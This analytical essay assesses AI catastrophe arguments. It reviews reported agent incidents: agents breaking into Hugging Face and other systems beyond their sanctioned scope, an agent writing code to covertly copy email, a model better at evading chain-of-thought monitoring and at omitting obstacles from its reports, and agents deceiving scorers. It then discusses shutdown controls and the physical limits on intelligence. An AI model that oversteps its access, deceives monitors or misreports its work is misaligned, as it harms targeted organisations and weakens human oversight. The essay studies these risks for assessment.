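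These cases are weaker evidence of unintended aims than the Hugging Face attack. A model that attacks the wrong company because its test environment is not properly isolated is mistaken about where it is, but it may still be trying to do what its developers asked. That models backed off or tried to abort even suggests some respect for the limits. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that all three companies used the same outside firm for the tests in which their models went wrong, so one contractor's errors may account for several incidents.

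The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14% if the runs were independent). Some of the agents tried to deceive people to get what they needed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but the comparison means little unless we know how many runs each model had.

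Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists an OpenAI research agent that accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. The article's one-line description does not make clear whether the agent bypassed a barrier or encountered none.

A case from October seems to have been mostly the experimenters' fault. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian report based on other coverage, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 of them probed Epoch AI's live website, looking for confidential test results. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this.

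In the strangest case, which OpenAI disclosed in November, one of the company's agents wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and no harm was done. The company suspects that this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but says it isn't sure.

| Case | Fault in the test | Unintended behaviour | Rung |
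|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks and missing safeguards | Strong evidence: agents knew they were out of bounds | Contained incident |
| Anthropic's four cases | Accidental internet access | Some, mixed with mistaken identity | Contained incidents |
| UK institute's tests | Not known | Unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs | Contained incident at most |
| Medicare portal | Not known | Unauthorised access | Contained incident |
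| Epoch AI's website | Instructions never to stop | Probing for confidential data | Contained incident |
| OpenAI's email programs | None known | Programs written but never run | No harm |

Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model caused no public incident.

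Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public. The case has not yet come to trial. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to 7 August, or about 340. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put the number of security incidents under investigation in the tens of thousands. Evidently these counts don't measure the same thing, and the higher ones include many trivial events.

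Together, the incidents establish the weak claim made in premise 2 of the destabilisation argument, that some AI systems pursue aims nobody intended. They sometimes do so even while acknowledging in their reasoning that they are breaking the rules. None of the incidents shows an AI keeping a harmful aim from one task to the next.

### How capable the attackers are

The UK institute tests how well AI models can carry out a long attack on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean the model got each step right about 96% of the time (0.96³² ≈ 0.27).

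The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 2% chance of catching the model at each step, it would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), and its overall success rate would drop from 30% to about 16%. Even fairly weak defences therefore help against a long attack, provided that someone responds to the alarms, but they help much less if the attacker can keep trying.

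### Reasons to expect containment

AI, including the agents in the Hugging Face attack, runs on chips in buildings that people own, power and repair. Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All the central coordinators they had identified were gone by that morning, and the attack quickly lost momentum. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policies.

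This dependence protects people only while they control the machines and know which ones to turn off. Agents with administrator access to a research cluster had already weakened that control. In Karnofsky's scenario, systems fake normal work or rent servers through human allies, so people would not know which machines to turn off. But nobody has yet reported a case in which people decided to shut down a misbehaving agent and could not.

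Imperfect systems also make mistakes that give them away. A week before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic through the shared software service that it crashed. They wrote down their plans in plain language, sometimes with great excitement. In about 7% of the records, agents had falsified some of the contents, but only in small and obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The attack is encouraging because it shows how visible misbehaviour can be, but it is a poor test of whether people would catch an AI that was hiding from them.

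Defenders can use AI too, and Grace suggested in 2022 that people with AI tools might keep up with AI agents. Hugging Face's response is a small example. Its staff used AI to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders, who can look for flaws in their own software before an attacker does. AND Magazine's *Part 2* describes a November case in which security firms, at least one of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, found critical flaws in the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. American agencies told the owners to repair their systems immediately or take them offline.

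#### Making institutions resilient

Narayanan and Kapoor particularly emphasise resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its cause. Resilience doesn't require predicting what an AI will want. A hospital that keeps a backup of its records on a disconnected machine can restore them whether the originals were destroyed by a malicious AI, a human criminal or a burst pipe.

Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that several American banks now limit how long their AI agents can work and which systems they can reach. The banks also keep passwords and activity records away from the agents, and are preparing backup plans so they can shut an agent down without stopping the business. No bank had suffered an incident of this kind at the time, so the banks were learning from incidents at other organisations.

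The companies have also accepted more outside scrutiny. In November OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

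### Reasons to doubt it

OpenAI took weeks to act on its warning signs, and in another case outsiders noticed the problem first. In September Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. A company is not monitoring its agents closely enough if a few volunteers with a search engine can discover what they have been doing.

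OpenAI has responded faster since July. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Two hours is much shorter than 68 days, but an attacker working at machine speed can still do a lot in that time. The improvement also depends on models continuing to reveal their plans. According to OpenAI's own safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

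A defender's AI might have the same fault as the attacker's. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July attack, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in it, to read the records. It described one plainly deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading. The investigators found no lies but could not rule them out. A defender can reduce this risk by using a model from a different company, as Hugging Face did, though it hadn't planned to. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face had to switch to a freely downloadable Chinese model running on its own machines. A small hospital without the staff or hardware to run such a model could not have done the same.

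Different companies' models may not differ enough, either. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up message boards without permission.

#### When switching off costs too much

An AI system is harder to turn off once people depend on it. All the major American banks already use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management, and they have backup plans because shutting an agent down would otherwise interrupt the work. As employees who used to do that work leave or forget how, a shutdown becomes more disruptive. Managers then have a reason to explain away a warning sign, especially if the same agents have worked well for a year.

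AI companies face a stronger version of this temptation, because agents now do much of their research. OpenAI paused its training in September at considerable cost, which is evidence that a company can choose to stop. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and it affected the company's own research. Nobody has yet had to switch off an AI system that a country's hospitals or banks depended on.

#### The weakest target

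Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker can choose where to strike. In July the agents got into Hugging Face with passwords that people had left on the internet. If a flaw affects a million websites and 99% of owners fix it within a week, 10,000 websites are still open to attack. Many will belong to small organisations with no security staff. The FBI warned in November that criminals were already using AI to automate break-ins from start to finish, so owners will have less time to fix flaws than they used to.

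This makes further incidents close to certain, but it is a weaker argument for catastrophe. The weakest websites are mostly poorly defended because little depends on them, and bringing down a country would also require defeating some well-protected targets. The exceptions are important targets with poor defences, such as a small town's water supply or a supplier whose software thousands of others install automatically.

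People's reactions to an incident could also make it worse. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the attack on Hugging Face would have been an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). When Hugging Face announced the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it, and OpenAI didn't publicly accept responsibility until five days later. If the target had been a power grid during a period of tension between two countries, one could have blamed the other and retaliated within those five days.

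### Observations that would count for or against premise 5

The most useful thing to track is probably how long it takes someone to stop an agent after its first forbidden act. If that time falls to minutes and stays there as models improve, premise 5 becomes harder to believe. Premise 5 becomes easier to believe if outsiders keep discovering incidents before developers do, or if companies keep most incidents private until a court case. The total number of incidents is less informative because it rises with the number of agents and the number of people looking for trouble.

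A single agent that kept running on computers outside its developer's control, after the developer had tried to stop it, would strongly support Premise 5. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks simplified versions of the skills this would require, including an AI's ability to copy itself to other machines. An incident that did lasting damage to an institution or a sector would also support the premise, as would a company that knowingly left misbehaving agents running because it couldn't manage without them.

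By contrast, it would be reassuring to see institutions with weak defences recover quickly from a serious attack, or a bank switch off its agents in an unannounced drill and carry on. Proof that monitoring catches an AI that is trying to hide from people would be better still. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three who investigated the July attack, calls it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thinks it might be the last one we get. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations with access to OpenAI's systems, is now examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this, and plans to publish two reports. A convincing finding that the safeguards would detect even a model doing its best to avoid them would be stronger evidence than any number of quickly contained accidents.

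## How much room physics leaves above the human brain

Premise A of the scaling argument is that the human brain is far from the physical limits on thinking machines. Part of this can be calculated, because physics limits how much computing a joule of energy or a kilogram of matter can provide. The rest depends on how well evolution optimised the brain.

### Why the brain is probably not the best possible thinker

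Evolution keeps small random changes that help an animal leave more descendants. It can't pass through a much worse design on the way to a better one, so it can get stuck where no small change helps, whereas an engineer can scrap the design and start again. Evolution has also had little time to refine whatever separates our brains from those of other apes, and it never selected for skill at algebra.

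Biology restricted the search further. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult's brain runs on about 20 watts, which our ancestors had to get from food. Neurons are slow, and people can combine their thinking only by talking or writing to each other. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) makes a similar case and adds that people differ significantly in intelligence. If the typical brain were already at a limit, nobody could be much cleverer than average.

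Some writers think the human brain is close to a physical limit. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick analysed how the size of nerve fibres and blood vessels restricts what a brain can store and process. They put a brain's maximum effective diameter at around 10–20 cm and concluded that the human brain is "at, or near, the capability limit". Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues that even if surgeons removed the birth canal's constraint on head size, adding neurons or speeding up their signals would soon run into physical limits. According to a post summarising Douglas Fox's article *The Limits of Intelligence*, fatter nerve fibres carry signals faster but push neurons further apart, which cancels the gain.

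These limits apply to brains built from neurons. If they are real, human intelligence stopped where it did because of what brains are made of, and a machine made of something else might go further.

This also supports Yudkowsky's point that it would be a strange coincidence if AI levelled off exactly at our level. The birth canal and the food supply limited the human brain, but they don't limit chips. If, for illustration, the ceiling on machines were equally likely to fall anywhere in the 20 orders of magnitude of computing above the brain, the chance of it falling in the first would be 1 in 20. However, the limits on humans and machines aren't completely unrelated, because developers train AI largely on human writing, which could hold it near the human level even if physics allows more.

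### Walsh's doubt and Yampolskiy's reply

Walsh doubts that the limits on intelligence lie far above the human level, partly because he has in mind limits that come from complexity rather than from the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number. Primate species with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh suggests that intelligence may have similar limits.

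Dunbar's number is an odd example to choose, because it is based on a pattern in which bigger brains raise the limit. But Walsh's general worry is still reasonable, because nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to rule out a ceiling just above the best human minds.

Yampolskiy thinks the limits may be too far off to matter. He compares them to the edge of an expanding universe, which a traveller would never reach even at the speed of light. He also suggests that the constants of physics might change over time, but this is a weak reason to expect more intelligent machines. Both writers describe only possibilities and give no figures, though figures do exist for computing hardware.

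### Landauer's limit

A computer that erases information has to give off heat. Rolf Landauer stated this principle in 1961, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Erasing a memory cell that holds one bit, a 0 or a 1, means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so both starting values end in the same state. Under the laws of physics, the difference between them can't disappear, so it ends up in the surroundings as heat.

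Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) gives the minimum energy as *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin,

$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2 \approx (1.38\times10^{-23}) \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

One joule is therefore enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the machine reduces the energy each erasure needs, but even a perfect refrigerator would use exactly as much energy as the cooling saved.

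To turn erasures into useful computing, Davidson and colleagues consider one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers. It takes in two numbers and gives out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for the steps in between. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put the chips of early 2025 at about 10¹³, which leaves a gap of

$$\log_{10}\frac{3\times10^{19}}{10^{13}} \approx 6.5\ \text{orders of magnitude}$$

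or a factor of about 3 million.

Ten erasures per operation is very optimistic for a chip like today's. An ordinary circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers in hundreds of logical steps and erases information in most of them. With 1,000 erasures per operation, the gap shrinks to 4.5 orders of magnitude.

Heat also jostles the parts of a chip at random, which can flip a switch by accident. If the chance of such a flip is *e* to the power −*E*/*kT*, where *E* is the energy holding the switch in place, then limiting errors to one in 10¹⁵ requires an *E* of about 35 *kT*, which is 50 times Landauer's minimum. Ordinary chips waste this energy every time a switch changes.

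Both corrections together leave room for a 600-fold improvement. This estimate is crude but not far from the roughly 200-fold improvement that Davidson and colleagues quote from Epoch AI for today's kind of chip. Most of the 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore depend on inventing a very different kind of computer.

### The brain on the same scale

To compare the brain with a chip, we need to know how much computing the brain does. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. One was to estimate the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Another was to take the computing that artificial systems use to approximate the job of one part of the brain, such as part of the visual cortex, and scale it up to the whole brain.

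Another method uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain's twenty watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so if each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than that.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. He says that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

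Dividing each figure by 20 watts puts the brain on the same scale as the chips:

| Operations per second that match the brain | Brain's operations per joule | Room below Landauer's limit, at ten erasures per operation | Power that chips doing 10¹³ operations per joule would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 7.8 orders | 1 watt |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 5.8 orders | 100 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.8 orders | 10 kilowatts |
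| 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | none | 100 megawatts |

On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is about five times as efficient as the chips and still nearly a million times below the limit. But across his plausible range, the chips could be anywhere from 20 times more efficient than the brain to 500 times less efficient. The last column covers only arithmetic. A real machine would also need enough memory and a way to move data fast enough to keep the chips busy.

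Some published figures are much higher. Sotala quotes an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that running an upload, a detailed copy of a particular brain, would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. At the top of that range, a brain would perform over a thousand operations with the energy needed to erase a single bit. The estimate is better read as the amount of computation needed to imitate a brain's biology on a computer, which could be far more than is needed to do the brain's job another way.

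#### Why efficiency matters less than it seems

*Brain Efficiency* explains why people argue about how close the brain is to physical limits. If the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the practical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, or reach those limits much sooner if AI speeds up the research. If the brain is already near the limits, hardware that matches it would have little room left to improve.

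That would slow the growth in computing per joule, but a machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. With chips that do 10¹³ operations per joule, it would perform 10²¹ operations a second, a million times Carlsmith's central estimate for one brain. Even if chips never improved again, a machine could still be made far larger than a brain.

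So premise A holds for hardware unless the computing speed needed to match the brain is close to the top of Carlsmith's range. If it were 10²¹ operations a second, the same data centre would equal one person. Better chips couldn't help much, because a brain that did that much computing on 20 watts would already be about as efficient as Landauer's limit allows.

### Beyond Landauer's limit, and the speed of light

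Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer would avoid such operations. For instance, instead of replacing two numbers with their sum, it could keep one of them alongside the sum and recover the other by subtraction. In principle, reversible computing needs no minimum amount of energy. In practice, the machine has to store its intermediate results until it can undo the steps that produced them, and it saves energy only if it runs slowly. Davidson and colleagues mention reversible computing as a way past the limit but don't quantify it.

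Signal speed is harder to get round. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels about 2.5 million times as fast. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* calculates how large a system can be if a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A system of nerve fibres could be at most about 60 cm across, whereas an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet.

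The faster a machine thinks, the smaller it has to be to stay closely coordinated. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of a machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person. For that machine to be as coordinated as a brain, relative to its own speed, a signal would have to cross it and return within a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the machine could be at most 150 metres across, which is still far larger than a brain. Anything larger would behave more like an organisation, with parts that work independently while they wait for signals from the others.

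The ultimate limits on matter are far higher than any of this. Yampolskiy refers to work on them by Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd. Bremermann's bound comes from dividing the energy in a piece of matter, *mc*², by Planck's constant *h*. For one kilogram,

$$\frac{mc^2}{h} \approx \frac{9\times10^{16}}{6.6\times10^{-34}} \approx 1.4\times10^{50}\ \text{bits per second}$$

Lloyd's calculation gives a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, some 35 orders of magnitude above the brain. A computer that reached this limit would have to turn all its matter into energy and would resemble a nuclear explosion. The limit rules out infinite computing power but doesn't help predict what anybody will build.

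### Adding up the room for improvement

Davidson and colleagues try to estimate the total distance to what they call effective physical limits. They measure it in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A training method that needs a tenth of the computing power therefore counts the same as having ten times as many chips. They call the work a "rough research note" and set aside regulation and other human obstacles.

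| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology | 2 with the present kind of chip, 6 near Landauer's limit |
| Chip production | 5 with solar power on Earth, 14 with the sun's whole output |

Since the improvements multiply, their orders of magnitude add. Better software alone gives 13 orders of magnitude, better chips raise the total to 19, and making more chips raises it to 24 on Earth, or 33 using the sun's entire energy output.

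The production figure is based on electricity use. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the total. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times, which multiply to 300,000. But 3,000 times today's energy use is roughly half of all the sunlight that reaches the ground, which would leave little for crops. Capturing the sun's entire output would add another factor of a billion.

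More chips need not mean a cleverer system. They could simply run more copies of the same one.

#### Testing the software figure

The software estimate is the most important, because better software needs no new factories or power stations. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. They compare this with a hypothetical GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ operations, assuming that training operations would grow from GPT-4 to GPT-6 by the same factor as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, it would need 100,000 times as many as a person to learn, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

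They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of the material they learn from is poor, and a better design than the brain's might learn more from the same experience. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

The assumed training run is much larger than the largest published estimate for a real one, which is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times the computation in a human lifetime of learning. With that figure, the gap falls from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the total becomes 6.7 to 14.7, with a midpoint of about 11. This correction assumes that a model trained with that much computation has learned as much as a person has, which is hard to judge because the models of autumn 2026 are ahead of people at some things and behind at others.

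The figure for a human lifetime is uncertain too. If matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, a lifetime of learning takes 10²² to 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training run used between 0.7 and 4.7 orders of magnitude more. The comparison also slightly favours the brain, because a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a new neural network starts with random numbers. Some of the computation that seems wasted in training may go towards redoing evolution's work.

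The least certain estimate is the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improving on the brain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* relies on similar estimates. Its author says he produced them by interviewing people about ways to beat the brain's efficiency, asking them to guess how large the gains would be, and having others review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that his range should arguably be much wider, which would make both very large and very small gains more likely.

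Even the low end of the corrected range, 6.7 orders of magnitude, is a five-million-fold improvement. Without the guesses about beating the brain, only the 500-fold gap between the largest training run and a human lifetime remains.

### From computing to ability

Ord points out that even an AI with unlimited effective compute might not be good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as arithmetic or coding. In fields where nobody can reliably score the answers, such training may stop working however many chips it uses. Ord adds that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing.

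Walsh also argues that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tried the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play quite well. He gives the example of an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

The processor could do this only because programmers already know how to write speech-recognition software. The dog's brain may have no equivalent software, in which case extra speed would just give the dog more time to think about other things. Physics allows machines with millions of times the computing power of a brain, but a person or an AI still has to find software that turns this power into better thinking.

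## Problems on which more intelligence helps little

Even if someone finds software that turns more computing power into better thinking, premise C of the scaling argument, that the tasks that matter reward the extra ability, could be false. On some problems, mathematics or physics guarantees that even an enormous increase in ability improves the results only slightly.

### Searches that keep doubling

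Imagine a lock with a row of switches, each of which has to be either up or down. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so every added switch doubles the work of trying them all. This is an exponential search. In the same time as before, a machine with a million times more computing power can handle only

$$\log_2 10^6 \approx 20$$

more switches. The 33 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues reach by using the sun's whole output would add about 110. If the work grew only as the square of the problem's size, a million times more computing would be enough for a problem a thousand times as large.

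Encryption relies on there being too many possible keys to try. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A data centre that tried 10²¹ keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all, and each extra bit in the key would double the time. An attacker does better to look for a mistake in the encryption software or to steal the key. Longer keys would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got into Hugging Face with passwords that people had left on the internet.

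With other problems, a better method helps far more than a faster machine, but only up to a point. In the travelling salesman problem, a driver has to visit a list of towns and return home by the shortest route. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. A cleverer method stores the shortest way to cover each group of towns and builds longer routes from those. It takes about 400 million steps, or less than half a second at the same speed, but the number of steps still roughly doubles with each added town.

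Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone shown a solution can check it quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method in over fifty years of looking. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either.

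NP-hardness matters less in practice than it seems to, because it concerns the exact answer in the worst case. A delivery company can accept a route 2% longer than the shortest. Real cases also tend to have structure that a good method can exploit. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a microchip, a task that would be infeasible if every case were as hard as the worst.

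In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (2026) argues that some stories of AI catastrophe are impossible because the AI would have to search an exponentially growing number of combinations. In one such story, an AI obsessed with making paperclips tries to eliminate every obstacle, which Heylighen says would include hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. The remedies also interfere with each other, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites invites rust. He concludes that no computer could examine all the combinations.

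Heylighen is right that nobody can eliminate every possible obstacle, but an AI could do a great deal of harm without doing so. It could deal with obstacles such as termites as they arose. Heylighen himself explains how language models avoid searching every possibility. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, yet a model writes one in about 13 seconds at 50 tokens a second, because it considers only plausible continuations at each step. He thinks models also acquire human values this way, since they learn what is plausible from human writing. But learning from human writing did not prevent AI agents from attacking Hugging Face.

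### Errors that keep growing

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through an example with a frictionless table and three round disks. Two balls that start almost together hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different angles, so they are further apart when they reach the next disk. If the disks have radius *R* and are *L* apart, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2*L*/*R*. With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

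Suppose that a player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the uncertainty is

$$5^{12} \times 10^{-10} \approx 0.024\ \text{metres}$$

or 2.4 cm, which is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better start, because fixing the position more precisely makes the speed less certain. A player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after about three bounces. A millionfold improvement in precision therefore buys about nine more.

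The same reasoning gives a formula for how long any forecast of a chaotic system stays useful:

$$T = \tau \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{e_0}\right)$$

Here *e*₀ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and τ (tau) is the time errors take to double. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days.

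In real weather the gain would be smaller. The formula assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate, but an error about one thundercloud grows much faster than an error about a whole storm system, so each further improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put the useful range of existing simulations at about 10 days. Beyond that, the simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* puts the limit for any forecaster at two weeks. Neither is a meteorological study, and the best simulations keep improving. But if both figures are roughly right, a perfect forecaster could predict only about four days further ahead than existing simulations.

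Some features of chaotic systems remain predictable. For example, forecasters can use past records to estimate how often it rains in Paris in March, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day two years from now. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could find statistical patterns people have missed, but they add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

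#### Steering without predicting

A pilot in rough air can't predict the next gust but can keep the wings level by correcting each tilt before it grows. Good pinball players also avoid relying on predictions of chaotic motion. Heninger observes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, so it spends little time among the disks. He treats this as a sign that skill has a ceiling in the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually looks like this, because sensible people avoid situations that require genius. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that intelligence is for pushing events in an intended direction, and another adds that an AI asked to solve problems would produce plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable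 things.

I think we can accept both the ceiling and the reply.

 

Steering has drawbacks that prediction doesn't. The agent has to keep watching and intervening, and each intervention gives other people another chance to notice and interfere. The agent also needs enough strength to make the corrections. A ship's captain can steer around a hurricane, for example, but nobody yet has the strength to change the hurricane's path.

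Human behaviour may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this affects the brain as a whole. If such chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, lasting control over a particular person. A fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't need that much control and only needs to know roughly what share will reply.

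### Facts that thinking cannot supply

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. The remaining 40% is irreducible error, which no predictor can remove because the outcome is partly random or the needed data do not exist. Someone who guesses heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Greater intelligence can raise that score by at most eight percentage points.

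Often the missing facts exist, but only an experiment can reveal them. Suppose 1,000 explanations fit everything anyone has observed. A yes-or-no experiment is guaranteed to rule out at most half of them, so a researcher needs ten experiments to be certain of finding the right one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A less skilled researcher whose experiments each rule out a tenth of the remaining explanations would need 66. At one experiment a week, skill saves more than a year, but even a perfect reasoner has to wait ten weeks, or at least one week with enough laboratories to run all ten at once.

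Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, doubts that the need for feedback would hold an AI back much in every field, because existing records can provide a lot of it. Chess players spend more time predicting moves in published grandmaster games and checking their answers than playing live opponents. An AI could test its understanding of people against online conversations in the same way. Sotala thinks that physics would probably require new experiments, whereas an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without them. It might gain enough power from the fields that are quickest to learn.

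Even complete information doesn't help a player whose position is already lost. In chess, a superintelligence left with only its king would lose to any competent amateur who had a king and queen. Strong players often escape bad positions because their opponents make mistakes, and they are less likely to get into such positions in the first place. But an AI that people have already disconnected cannot use its intelligence to turn itself back on.

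#### Heylighen's diminishing returns

Heylighen argues that more computing greatly improves performance on well-structured problems, such as chess or proving theorems, but brings diminishing returns on most important decisions. These concern societies, markets or ecosystems, where unforeseen events keep occurring and reliable data run out. For example, no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has minute-by-minute records of people's feelings and circumstances. Heylighen therefore doubts that an AI could become vastly more intelligent just by rewriting its own software, since doing so would give it no new information about the outside world.

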